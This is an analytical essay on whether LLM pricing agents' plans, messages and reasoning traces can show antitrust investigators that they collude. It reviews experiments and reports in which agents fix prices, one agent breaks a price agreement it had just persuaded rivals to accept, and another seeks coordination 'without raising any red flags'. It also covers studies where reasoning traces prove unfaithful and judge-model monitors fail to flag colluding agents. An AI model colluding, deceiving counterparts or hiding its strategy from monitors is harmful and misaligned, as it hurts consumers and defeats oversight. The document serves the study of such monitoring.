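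In another 21 runs, one firm used the profit prompt and the other the sales prompt. Both still charged more than the Nash price, but the agent with the sales prompt charged less than its rival and earned more. The agent with the profit prompt charged less than it had against a copy of itself, which suggests that it was adjusting to its rival rather than simply settling on a high price. Prompt wording also affected bidding in auctions. Agents told that lower bids mean higher profits kept an average profit of 11.5 per cent of the item's value, while those told that higher bids win more often bid almost the full value and kept 0.6 per cent.

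In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated their GPT-4 profit-prompt experiment with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier, at high reasoning effort. Over the last 50 periods of 21 runs, the average price was 1.79 and the average profit 27.19, so Δ was 0.43. GPT-5.2 still priced well above the Nash level, though it earned less than GPT-4 had with the same prompt. Fish and colleagues report only prices and profits for the newer model. They do not analyse its notes or say whether they could read its internal reasoning. Their findings about text and its effect on prices therefore all concern GPT-4.

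### Price-war language in the notes

Each agent rewrote its plans file every period, so the 42 runs of the main experiment produced 25,200 versions. Fish and colleagues split these into 88,419 sentences, counting each list item as a sentence, and found 239 that contained "price war" or "pricing war".

An agent that mentions a price war may want to avoid one or start one. To tell which, Fish and colleagues used an embedding model, which converts sentences into lists of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. They checked whether each of the 239 sentences was closer to reference sentences such as "Avoid a price war" or to ones such as "Start a price war". They found 221 closer to avoidance, 60.4 per cent of them from the profit prompt. The method correctly sorted all 14 sentences in a validation test, but it has only two categories. One agent planned to hold its price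 at around $10 if a price war broke out and its competitor went below cost, which is neither avoiding a war nor starting one.

The profit prompt produced 49.0 per cent of all the sentences and the sales prompt 51.0 per cent, so the rates of price-war avoidance were:

Profit prompt: (0.604 × 221) / (0.490 × 88,419) ≈ 0.31 per cent

Sales prompt: (0.396 × 221) / (0.510 × 88,419) ≈ 0.19 per cent

The ratio between them is about 1.6. An investigator who searched a sample of a firm's files for the phrase would probably miss it, because it appears in roughly one plans file in a hundred. A search of the complete log would probably find it under either prompt, because each agent writes 300 files in a run. On average, an agent with the profit prompt wrote 3.4 sentences containing the phrase and an agent with the sales prompt wrote 2.3, so a hit would hardly show which prompt an agent had. The sentences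 may also be unevenly spread, since agents copy their notes forward and a few agents could account for many of the 239.

The ratio of 1.6 compares agents with high prices to agents with even higher prices, so it does not measure how well the phrase separates colluding agents from competing ones. To calculate the kind of likelihood ratio that Harrington uses, an investigator would also need notes from agents that priced competitively, and neither prompt produced any such agents.

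A later experiment further weakens the connection between writing about price wars and charging higher prices. At Harrington's suggestion, Fish and colleagues modified the sales prompt to tell agents to prefer earlier profit to later profit. In theory, an agent that gives less weight to future profit is less deterred by retaliation and should charge less. In 12 runs in March and April 2025, the average price was 1.685, almost exactly what it had been with the original sales prompt. Yet a plans file from the modified prompt was 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars as one from the original. It was even slightly more likely to do so than a file from the profit prompt, though that difference was not statistically significant. Ranking the agents by how often they wrote about price wars would have grouped these agents with those that charged the most, even though their prices matched those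 of agents that charged less. Fish and colleagues speculate that mentioning the future at all, even to play it down, led the model to focus on it.

Notes that mention a "price war" would not all interest an investigator equally. Most show ordinary prudence about the firm's own profit. But one agent with the profit prompt wrote that it should avoid cuts "that could initiate a price war, impacting overall industry profits", although its instructions concerned only its own user's profit. Weighing a competitor's profit as well as one's own is closer to what a cartel does, but the words may equally be a stock expression. Fish and colleagues say that nobody knows what in GPT-4's training leads it to avoid price wars, and they suggest that pricing models may learn from published antitrust cases and research, including their own. A keyword search for "price war" would miss the agent that planned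 a cautious response to a competitor's low price, "avoiding intense price competition".

To look beyond one phrase, Fish and colleagues sorted all 88,419 sentences into 20 clusters by meaning and had another model, GPT-4o, summarise each cluster in four words. The cluster most characteristic of the profit prompt was about keeping prices within a range that had been profitable, and the one most characteristic of the sales prompt was about undercutting the competitor. Overall, agents with the profit prompt wrote more about sustaining prices and reacting to the competitor, while those with the sales prompt wrote more about undercutting and exploration.

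These labels can misdescribe their clusters. The cluster second most characteristic of the profit prompt is labelled "Explore reducing costs, increase profitability", and in one of its sentences an agent plans to "coordinate with the production team". The agent had no production team and its unit cost was fixed, so this is stock business language that cannot have affected the price in the way it describes. GPT-4o wrote the label from the ten sentences nearest the cluster's centre, but when Fish and colleagues drew ten sentences from the cluster at random, none was about production costs. The undercutting cluster is much more coherent, since all ten of its random sentences are about undercutting.

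Even where the labels are accurate, the clusters show only that prompts, notes and prices vary together. The sales prompt mentions pricing below the competitor and aggressive options for gathering data, and the agents' notes repeat these ideas, sometimes nearly word for word. The prompt might have lowered the price directly and separately influenced what the agents wrote. If so, editing the notes would not change the price.

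### Implanting a different plan

The notes as a whole help the agents. In the single-seller market, GPT-4 agents found the monopoly price in all 12 runs when they kept both the plans file and the insights file, but in only 6 of 12 when the experimenters wiped both files after every period. The agents without memory still wrote notes before setting each price, so they lost only the ability to read them later. Agents succeeded in 11 runs when only the plans file was wiped and in 12 when only the insights file was wiped. Either file alone was therefore enough in nearly every run, and the result does not show that any particular sentence matters.

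To test whether particular sentences affect prices, Fish and colleagues developed a method they call implantation. They restored a finished run to the moment before a chosen period, with the same prompt and price history. They replaced one agent's entire plans file with a single sentence from another run, such as one advising against constant undercutting because it risked a price war. They also emptied the insights file, in case its contents contradicted the new plan. The model then set a price, which they compared with the price in the same period of the original run.

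They did this with three sentences about avoiding price wars, for both agents in all 42 runs and for each of periods 2 to 13, which makes 3 × 2 × 42 × 12 = 3,024 observations. They then repeated the procedure with four sentences about undercutting, for another 4,032. The average changes in price were:

| Implanted sentence | All runs | Profit prompt | Sales prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a price war | +0.039 | +0.020 | +0.058 |
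| Undercut the competitor | −0.038 | −0.050 | −0.025 |
| Difference | 0.077 | 0.070 | 0.083 |

An agent's notes can therefore change its price in the direction a human reader would expect. This result is stronger evidence than the sentence counts because it rules out the possibility that the plans file has no effect on prices. Experimenters cannot run the same test on a human manager, since they cannot swap the manager's beliefs while holding everything else fixed.

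The effect is small, however. The rise of 0.039 is about 4 per cent of the monopoly markup of 0.925, and less than a tenth of the gap between the Nash price and the monopoly price. Real plans files also averaged three or four sentences, so a sentence about price wars probably had more influence as the agent's entire plan than it would have had among others.

The experimenters also changed more than one thing at a time, as they acknowledge. Erasing the old notes could itself have raised or lowered the price. If it changed the price by some amount e, and the two kinds of sentence added a and u, then

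e + a = 0.039

e + u = −0.038

Subtracting one from the other gives a − u = 0.077, whatever e is, provided the erasure had the same effect in both experiments. So the choice between the two kinds of sentence made a difference of about 0.08, but the experiments don't show how much of the 0.039 came from the words about price wars. A control with a neutral sentence would have separated the effect of those words from the effect of the erasure.

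The price-war sentences raised prices less under the profit prompt. Fish and colleagues take this as a sign that the profit prompt already disposes agents to avoid price wars, even though the agents seldom write about them. If they are right, most of what keeps the price up never appears in the notes as a concern about price wars, and an investigator who reads the notes will usually find nothing.

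The figures also fit a simpler explanation. The effects of the two kinds of sentence differ by a similar amount under both prompts, 0.070 and 0.083. The original price, however, was nearer the price-war result under the profit prompt and nearer the undercutting result under the sales prompt. Something was already keeping prices up under the profit prompt, but it need not have been a fear of retaliation. It could have been a reason the agents stated openly in notes that the experimenters then erased, such as the belief that a certain range of prices had earned the most.

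The wording of the implanted sentences leaves a similar doubt. Each of the three price-war sentences combines a reason with an instruction, such as not to cut the price drastically. An agent that followed the instruction would charge more whatever the reason. One agent in the main experiment wrote that it should avoid radical price changes to keep its customers' trust. Implanting that sentence for comparison with the price-war sentences would have shown whether the reason made any difference. One of the four undercutting sentences is also ambiguous, because it recommends aggressive undercutting "when the competitor's price drops", which could describe retaliation as easily as competition.

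The result has other limits. Fish and colleagues measured only the next price, and only in the first 13 periods, when agents had little price history to rely on. Each original price serves as the comparison for several observations, so the observations are not independent and the very small p-values probably overstate the certainty. They edited only the two files, not the "observations and thoughts" that an agent writes immediately before its price, which are closer to what most people mean by a reasoning trace.

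The experiment shows a court that a note about price wars can raise a price, but it does not show that a particular note did so in a particular week. To show that, an investigator would have to restore the agent to its state that week, remove the note and see whether the price changed.

Fish and colleagues also looked for actual retaliation by estimating how an agent's price depended on both firms' prices in the previous period. With the profit prompt, a competitor's price that was 0.10 lower was associated with the agent's price being about 0.010 lower in the next period, and roughly half of that change carried over to the period after. With the sales prompt, the response was only 0.002 and less persistent. They interpret this as a scheme of rewards and punishments that is steeper under the profit prompt. If so, a cut from 1.925 to 1.60 would provoke an average cut of only about 0.03 in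 response, far too little to make the original cut unprofitable. But the estimate averages over ordinary price movements, most of them presumably small, and an agent might react differently to a deep cut.

### Messages between agents

All of this text was private to the agent that wrote it, but when agents can write to each other, some openly propose fixing prices. Fish and colleagues cite Vending-Bench Arena, an experiment in which Andon Labs has several models run competing vending machines at the same location. Futurism reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel there. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes that later model as still joining cartels, though less often than its predecessors. In other simulations, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Anthropic's later model Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with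 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8.

The agents' messages are not always sincere. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its competitors, who all paid $1.50 a bottle for their drinks, to charge at least $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 as soon as they agreed. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Anthropic's Opus 5 recognised at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, but later proposed price floors and broke 11 truces. Sol's message was a poor predictor of its next price, but it was still an offer that its competitors accepted.

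Auction experiments have produced similar messages. In *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, three buyers and three sellers could use a chat channel, with no suggestion of what it was for. Sellers proposed minimum prices and took turns winning. OpenAI's o3 model rated the illegality of the logs at 7 or more out of 10 in 19 to 75 per cent of games, depending on the model playing. Some of the high scores are questionable because they were given for a price agreement between a seller and a buyer, which alone does not make a cartel.

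In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) scored sellers' private reasoning separately from their messages. Five sellers and five buyers traded for 30 rounds in a market with a competitive price of $90. Sellers who could message each other showed more signs of coordination in their private reasoning and asked for more than $90. Sellers who could not message each other also showed some cooperative tendencies in their reasoning, but after the first ten rounds they no longer asked for more than $90. An investigator who read only this second group's reasoning could have suspected a cartel even though prices were competitive.

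Agents that openly discuss coordination do not always charge high prices. In *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs* (2026), Neves and Bussmann let pairs of agents talk before setting prices in a market with a Nash price of $6 and a monopoly price of $8. Two agents built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash agreed to raise their prices by 5 to 10 cents in the next round. Later, one wrote that explicit collusion was "off the table", and the other looked for a way to coordinate "without raising any red flags". Their median prices were about $6.80, compared with $7.30 for agents that could not talk. When the same model worked in Portuguese, median prices were $8.30 without conversation but $4.95 and $5.44 with it, below the competitive level. They present one representative run for each condition, so the size of these differences is uncertain. But if two sales managers had agreed to raise prices by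 5 to 10 cents, the agreement would have been illegal per se, whatever happened to prices.

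## Whether the written reasoning matches the pricing

Implantation shows that giving an agent a sentence can change its price, but not whether an agent accurately reports what changed its price when it writes unprompted. Researchers have studied this question in language models generally since 2023, mostly using exam questions, and their results give some idea of what to expect from pricing agents.

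### Tests of faithfulness outside pricing

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues planted biases in prompts, for example by attributing a suggested answer to an expert, and checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned them. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that the biases systematically changed the answers but the reasoning left them out. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) then tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models. When a hint had changed the answer, the reasoning mentioned it 25 per cent of the time for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Traces that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so the detail in a trace is not evidence that it is faithful.

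The remark about undercutting in Fish and colleagues' sales prompt was something like a hint. An agent could cut its price because of that remark but attribute the cut entirely to market conditions.

Young repeated the hint test on 12 models whose developers publish the parameters, and the hints changed 10,276 answers. The share of these cases in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training method than on its size. A rate measured on one model is therefore a poor guide to another's. A keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the models' thinking but only 28.6 per cent of the answers that followed, so if a firm logs only the final explanation, an investigator may miss most of them. The percentages are also uncertain, because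 three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

Hint tests detect omissions from the trace. A trace may also be irrelevant because the model settled on its answer before writing anything. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested for this by cutting a model's reasoning short after each sentence and asking for its answer. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60 per cent of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10 per cent of the time on three sets of science questions. The tasks ranked in nearly the same order when the researchers inserted mistakes into the reasoning. How much a model's answers depend on its written reasoning can therefore vary widely from task to task.

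Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models' written reasoning was less faithful on most tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) questions that interpretation because the measure may partly track ability, since a large model may be able to reach the answer without the written reasoning. The distinction hardly matters in a pricing case, because either way the written reasoning did not produce the price.

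The problem may be growing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra can do far more than earlier models without written reasoning, and that its traces are substantially less informative to monitors than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the decline comes from shorter traces, some of them empty or nearly so. In two of the test environments, however, Astra's traces remained less informative even at equal length. Experimenters changed the prompt in a way that shifted the model's answers, and the trace contained what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 also reports "weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor", because the model is unusually good at controlling the content of its thinking text.

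*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of unfaithful trace. The model may make up reasons for an answer it has already chosen. It may need to write the text to compute its answer, even though the words don't describe the computation. Or it may hide its real reasoning in its choice of words. Each kind needs its own test, and none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publishes results for all three. An investigator therefore can't look up how far to trust a given model's traces.

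Examining the model's internal activations does not easily settle the matter either. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recognise from these activations whether the model's written analysis contained a given reasoning step. The classifiers did well, but classifiers given only the text did too. The first set may therefore have detected little more than the model's encoding of its own text.

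The most favourable recent evidence comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They asked 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, for yes-or-no judgements such as whether a patient has heart disease. They then measured faithfulness by prediction, as the share of the possible improvement that an explanation gives other models guessing the answer to a similar case:

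gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 79 per cent with it, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30, meaning the explanation removes 30 per cent of their errors. The gain ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 across the 18 models, and the conclusion held when predictors read reasoning traces instead of explanations written for users. A model's own explanation also helped predictors more than one from a stronger outside model, which suggests that models have some self-knowledge.

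But between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one scenario, GPT-5.2 chose not to swerve a car, which killed four men instead of four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, it swerved. An auditor who reads thousands of explanations can tolerate that error rate, but a court that relies on one sentence from one week needs some other reason to think that sentence is not misleading.

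### How Lee and Park compared text with prices

None of these experiments involved a market. Lee and Park compared text with prices directly. They ran nine models for 300 rounds in the two-firm pricing game and eight of them in a three-firm version, with all firms in a run using the same model. They used one prompt with the goal of earning the highest long-run profit and another that added that a lower price may attract the competitor's customers. Each agent saw only the previous round's prices and its own cumulative profit, whereas Fish and colleagues' agents saw 100 periods. Lee and Park also instructed the agents to reason step by step, so the traces were written on request and may differ from a reasoning model's own working.

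For each run of the two-firm game, Lee and Park drew two diagrams of causes and effects. The first shows what the agent claimed. Another language model, Qwen-2.5 32B, read every trace and listed each claim that one of eight variables affects another. The variables were the agent's price, demand and profit, its competitor's price and demand, market share, long-term strategy and the risk of a price war. Lee and Park included a claim in the diagram if it appeared in at least 5 of the 300 rounds.

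The experimenters checked this extraction by hand on 40 traces. Of 137 extracted links, 119 were in the text, and the extractor missed 9 others. Thirteen of its 18 errors named the wrong cause, such as attributing an effect of the agent's own price to the competitor's price. This matters in an antitrust case because it can make an agent that was tracking its own sales look as if it was tracking its rival. All 40 traces came from GPT-5 and Qwen-2.5 32B, so the check did not cover the Claude models.

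The second diagram shows which variables moved together in the data. A Granger test checks whether recent values of one variable improve a forecast of another based only on that variable's own past. If the competitor's recent prices help predict the agent's next price, the diagram has an arrow from the competitor's price to the agent's. Lee and Park looked back up to five rounds and added the links found by PCMCI+, a second method that can also detect dependence within a single round.

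They then cut both diagrams down to the four variables that every model's traces mentioned: the agent's price, demand and profit, and the competitor's price. Two numbers describe the match. Overlap, J, is the number of linked pairs that appear in both diagrams divided by the number that appear in either. Direction, φ, is the share of the common pairs for which cause and effect run the same way. The structural score combines them:

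C = (3J + 2φ + 1) / 6

Suppose a trace links price with demand, price with profit, and the competitor's price with the agent's own. The data show the first two links but not the third, and also show a link between demand and profit. Two of the four linked pairs appear in both the trace and the data, so J = 0.5. If the direction agrees for one of those two, φ = 0.5 and C = 0.58. Lee and Park describe rescaling the score so that it starts at 0, but six of the nine scores they print, including GPT-5's, match the formula above, which gives 0.17 to a trace that matches nothing.

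A separate measure concerns posture. A word search classed each trace as competitive, cooperative or neutral. The price in the same round counted as cooperative if it was above the competitor's previous price by more than a set margin, competitive if it was below by more than that margin, and neutral otherwise. This gives two distributions over the 300 rounds, S for the stated posture and B for the behaviour. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far apart they are by comparing each with their average, M:

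JSD = ½ Σ S log₂(S/M) + ½ Σ B log₂(B/M)

The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. An agent that wrote cooperatively in 40 per cent of rounds and neutrally in the rest, while always charging its competitor's last price, would have a divergence of 0.24.

### What the nine models did

The profit gains (Δ) that Lee and Park report for the two-firm game are too high. Their appendix gives profits of 0.183 at the Nash price and 0.316 at the monopoly price, per unit of market size, but the game as they describe it yields 0.223 and 0.338. The two prices are right, but the appendix's demand formula leaves out μ, the degree of differentiation. The round-by-round results indicate that Lee and Park used the appendix's profits to calculate Δ. For several models, the highest Δ in any round is 1.161. Δ should never exceed 1, because two firms' average profit cannot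 exceed the monopoly level. With the appendix's profits, however, monopoly pricing gives a Δ of 1.16, and Nash pricing gives 0.30 instead of 0.

The error can be corrected by converting the printed Δ back to a profit and recalculating it with the right benchmarks. GPT-5's printed Δ of 0.561 corresponds to a profit of 0.183 + 0.561 × 0.133 = 0.258, which gives a corrected Δ of (0.258 − 0.223) / (0.338 − 0.223) ≈ 0.30. The three-firm benchmarks are about right and need no correction.

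| Model | Δ, two firms, as printed | Δ, two firms, corrected | Structural score | Divergence | Δ, three firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.978 | 0.79 | 0.678 | 0.096 | 0.359 |
| GPT-5 | 0.561 | 0.30 | 0.937 | 0.232 | 0.271 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.370 | 0.08 | 0.861 | 0.029 | 0.185 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.181 | −0.14 | 0.892 | 0.226 | 0.096 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.298 | −0.70 | 0.856 | 0.333 | −0.548 |
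| Qwen-2.5 7B | −0.815 | −1.30 | 0.773 | 0.463 | −0.684 |
| Gemma 9B | −0.887 | −1.38 | 0.681 | 0.334 | not run |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | −1.134 | −1.67 | 0.699 | 0.411 | −0.585 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.196 | −2.90 | 0.672 | 0.352 | −1.573 |

Only Sonnet stays close to monopoly profit with two firms. GPT-5 earns moderately more than the Nash profit. Haiku's average combines two different results, a corrected Δ of about 0.49 under the profit prompt and −0.32 under the other. All six open models earn less than they would in competition, and Llama sells below cost on average.

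The correction also undoes one of Lee and Park's secondary findings, that collusion weakens in all three commercial models when a third firm enters, as economic theory would suggest. On the corrected scale, it weakens clearly only for Sonnet, while GPT-5's Δ barely changes and Haiku's rises.

Their main result is that faithfulness has no simple relationship to collusion. GPT-5 has the highest structural score and still prices above the Nash level. Sonnet earns the highest profits and ranks eighth of nine on structure and second on posture. For the two-firm game, they report a rank correlation of −0.30 between Δ and the structural score, far from statistically significant. But the nine averages they print give +0.50, whichever version of Δ is used. Without Sonnet, that correlation rises to +0.95. With three firms, where they measured faithfulness differently, the correlation across runs is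 0.25 (p = 0.083).

With only nine models, the +0.50 correlation could be chance, and dropping Sonnet after seeing the results would not be a fair test. Even a strong correlation would not mean much here, because the models at the bottom of the table cannot play the game, and a model that sells below cost will probably describe the market badly too. The same problem applies to the rank correlation of −0.80 between divergence and Δ. More profitable models wrote text that fitted their prices better, but they are also the more capable models.

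The small number of runs limits what the results can show. With two firms, each Claude model had six runs, three per prompt, and GPT-5 had ten. With three firms and the profit prompt, Sonnet's average Δ over three runs was 0.406, with a standard deviation of 0.69. The standard error is therefore about 0.40, so those three runs alone do not show that Sonnet priced above the Nash level.

### What the scores leave out

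An agent can get a high structural score without reporting why it chose its price. The four variables form six pairs, and the demand formula alone links the variables in five of them, because demand depends on both prices and profit depends on demand and the agent's own price. An agent that writes "a lower price will raise my sales" has described the market correctly, even if it set its price for some other reason. Only the link between the two firms' prices depends entirely on how the agents behave. GPT-5's overlap of 0.917 means a disagreement over about one pair every two runs, but most of the agreement could come from knowing how shops work.

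The score excludes the risk of a price war. The extractor searched for it, but Lee and Park removed it, along with long-term strategy, because no column of data records either. A court therefore cannot use their structural result to determine whether an agent that wrote about price wars was deterred by the risk of one.

The three-firm measure is weaker still. It counts an agent as attending to a rival if its traces refer to that rival's price in at least a set number of rounds, again about 5 of 300. Since the prompt supplies both rivals' prices every round, almost any agent will pass. In Lee and Park's representative run, GPT-5 and Sonnet both referred to every rival, so the comparison depended entirely on how many of the six possible links the Granger test found in the prices, which was six for GPT-5 and one for Sonnet. The printed averages (0.594 for GPT-5, 0.406 for Sonnet and 0.341 for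 Haiku) are also hard to reconcile with the stated formula. GPT-5's two networks matched perfectly in five of six runs, which should give an average of at least 0.83.

Sonnet's low figure can be explained by its stable prices. In an example run with three firms, they settled near the monopoly level within 20 rounds and stayed there, while GPT-5's went through a price war and recovered. A Granger test needs prices that vary, because if every firm charges 2.00 in every round, no firm's past price helps to predict another's. A trace that mentions the rivals then looks unfaithful even if it is accurate.

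Observed prices are least able to confirm or refute an agent's explanation when collusion is stable. An agent that writes "if I cut, my rival will match me" is predicting what would follow a price cut. If that belief consistently keeps the agent from cutting, the price record contains nothing to check the prediction against. The implantation experiment and the prediction test of Mayne and colleagues avoid this problem because the experimenter changes something and observes what the model does next.

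The posture measure has the same problem with steady prices. If two firms both charge the monopoly price of 1.925 every round, neither prices above or below the other's last price, so every round counts as neutral. The same is true if both charge the Nash price of 1.473. An agent that held the monopoly price and wrote about cooperation in every round would get the worst possible divergence score, 1, while one that wrote neutral text at the same price would get the best, 0. An agent that charges 1.15 after its rival charged 1.05 may also count as cooperative during a price war.

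Two identical agents can't both keep pricing above each other's last price, because prices would have to go on rising. Sonnet's median round in the two-firm game was within a few per cent of monopoly profit, so many of its rounds were probably neutral by this definition. Its low divergence may therefore come more from neutral words paired with neutral prices than from cooperative words paired with cooperative prices. Lee and Park do not report the distributions that would show whether this is the case. They also compare words and prices by their totals over a run rather than round by round, so an agent could write cooperatively in the first half, price cooperatively in the second, and still appear consistent.

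### Faithful and collusive at once

In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park conclude that a trace can be faithful while the agent colludes. This is logically possible, since an agent could accurately report that it holds the monopoly price because its rival would retaliate against a price cut.

Their data add less to this than the scores suggest. The best example is GPT-5, which had ten runs and a corrected Δ of 0.30, and its score mostly reflects whether it understood the market. In its median round under the second prompt, it earned barely more than the Nash profit. The experimenters also did not test whether any of the models punished a price cut, so "collusive" applies only in the broad sense of earning supracompetitive profits. The result does rule out finding colluders by screening for agents whose stated causes do not match their data, because GPT-5 would have been the first agent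 cleared.

The paper's subtitle makes a much stronger claim, that chain-of-thought monitoring "cannot detect collusion" in these agents. Lee and Park measured whether the traces were faithful. They did not test monitorability by asking a monitor to identify the colluding agents from the traces and counting its hits and false alarms. If anything, faithful traces should make collusion easier to detect, because a monitor need only read them.

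They concede as much for the Claude models in their own discussion, where they write that a regulator "could identify coordination from the reasoning alone", though no mismatch between text and data would prompt the regulator to look. They also report that cooperative language never appeared in the traces of the six open models, all of which earned less than the Nash profit once Δ is corrected. A crude search for such language would have correctly cleared all six. This result points the opposite way from the subtitle, but it covers only half of a detection test, and an easy half, since it is not hard to tell Sonnet from a small model that sells below cost.

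Whether a monitor detects an agent's strategy may depend on which text it reads. *Oversight is Not Compliance*, a 2026 study of pricing agents under antitrust regulation, compares an agent's private notes, its public justification and a structured field in which it discloses its own conduct. Sometimes the public justification left out strategy that was plain in the notes, and in other cases the notes did not reveal the strategy. The disclosure field was the clearest of the three, but none was reliable, because the agent wrote each for its own purposes and not for an auditor. Lee and Park had only one text per round, so they could not make this comparison.

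The study's data allow a more useful comparison. Haiku priced well above the Nash level under the profit prompt and fell below Nash profit under the other, so there are runs of the same model in the same market with and without supracompetitive profits. If a reader could recognise a difference between the two sets of traces, the traces would be evidence of something beyond the model's general ability or habits of phrase. But the published faithfulness scores pool the two prompts, and the study does not report whether anyone could tell the traces apart.

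## Whether a reader can identify collusive agents from their reasoning

In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, Matthew Riemer, Tommaso Tosato and colleagues asked other language models to identify colluding agents from the agents' reasoning traces, a test Lee and Park did not run. The models failed, and the team concluded that nobody can rely on reasoning traces to detect collusion, but the published scores support a narrower conclusion.

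### The judging experiment

Riemer and colleagues used copies of a small DeepSeek-R1 model, with 7 billion parameters, as the pricing agents in the two-firm game. They altered the model's internal activity to make its pricing more collusive in some runs and more competitive in others. With the unaltered model, this made seven versions of the agent, all given the same prompt. Average prices ranged from 1.494, just above the Nash price, to 1.766.

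Each version produced about 12,000 traces. A judge read one trace at a time and answered whether it believed "this agent is colluding with the other agent over the prices". The first judge was the same small model that set the prices. For each version, Riemer and colleagues averaged the probability it gave to "Yes" as its next word. While Δ rose from 0.013 to 0.781, the average stayed between 32.4 and 34.3 per cent.

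They then repeated the exercise with a panel of seven judges, including Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, and also asked each judge for a score from 1 to 10. Across the panel, the rank correlation between the strength of the alteration and the probability of "Yes" was 0.025 (p = 0.867). For the scores it was −0.277 (p = 0.054), so if anything the judges rated the more collusive agents as less collusive. These are the results for five of the seven versions:

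| Alteration | Average price | Δ | First judge's probability | Llama-3.3-70B's score | GPT-OSS-120B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, towards competition | 1.494 | 0.013 | 32.4% | 7.60 | 4.66 |
| Moderate, towards competition | 1.506 | 0.045 | 33.6% | 6.91 | 3.78 |
| None | 1.669 | 0.442 | 34.3% | 6.21 | 3.54 |
| Moderate, towards collusion | 1.738 | 0.625 | 32.4% | 4.40 | 2.93 |
| Strong, towards collusion | 1.766 | 0.781 | 33.7% | 3.22 | 2.68 |

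Traces the judges thought likely to be collusive contained lines such as "the best strategy is to match the competitor's price" and "when both of us set the same price, we both get consistent profits". Traces they thought competitive contained "$1.49 is a more competitive price point" and "setting a higher price than the competitor would risk losing customers". Riemer and colleagues call these textbook examples of each kind of thinking.

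In this game, however, three of the four lines could come from either kind of agent. Two identical firms charge the same price as each other at both the Nash and monopoly levels, and a firm that prices above its rival loses customers at any level. Only the line that names a price distinguishes the two kinds of agent, and an auditor can look up that price without reading the trace.

### What a flag from this judge is worth

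Suppose the judge flagged 33.7 per cent of the traces from the most collusive version and 32.4 per cent of those from the most competitive one. The likelihood ratio would be 33.7 / 32.4 = 1.04. An investigator who already puts the chance of collusion at 20 per cent, which is odds of 0.25, would update as follows after a flag:

0.25 × 1.04 = 0.26

0.26 / 1.26 ≈ 0.206

The flag raises the suspicion from 20 per cent to about 20.6 per cent.

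This is a simplification, because the two figures are average probabilities, not flag rates. A judge that gave every trace a probability of 33 per cent would flag none of them at a threshold of one half. Two sets of traces can also have nearly the same average but different spreads, and a well-chosen threshold would then separate them better than the averages suggest. However, the version with a Δ of 0.625 received the same average as the most competitive version, so the ratio for that pair is 1.

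Weak evidence can add up over many traces. If the two rates were exact and every trace were independent, an investigator would need about 6,000 traces, on average, to reach a combined ratio of 10. An agent that reprices every hour writes that many in 250 days. But one agent's traces share similar phrasing, so they are far from independent. The gap of 1.3 points is also smaller than the variation among the seven versions, and that variation did not track their prices.

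### Whether the text stayed the same

Riemer and colleagues conclude that the alteration changed the agents' behaviour "without affecting the semantic content" of their reasoning, but the scores from their own panel contradict this. The average scores given by two judges, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-OSS-120B, fell at every step from the most competitive version to the most collusive. Two other judges' scores fell almost as steadily. The pooled correlation hides these trends because the judges used the scale differently. Llama-3.3-70B's lowest average, 3.22, is higher than most of the averages from the other six.

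So the text did change in a way some readers could detect, but they interpreted the change backwards. An investigator who relied on Llama-3.3-70B would have suspected the competitive agents and cleared the collusive ones. Testing the judge first on agents whose pricing was already known would have made the error obvious, and reversing the scores might then have given a usable test. It would still be a test of averages over thousands of traces, because the published figures do not show how well any judge classified individual traces.

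Riemer and colleagues do not explain the reversal. It may occur because an agent pricing near 1.49 writes more about matching its rival, which the judges associate with collusion, while an agent earning well at 1.77 writes mostly about its own profit.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, distinguish two sources of error in monitoring an agent's reasoning. The first, which they call the information gap, occurs when the monitor cannot predict from the trace what the agent will do. The second, elicitation error, occurs when the monitor predicts the behavior correctly but misjudges whether it counts as the property being monitored. Elicitation error can come from a weak monitor or an ambiguous definition of the property, and they expect it to be the larger problem with current models.

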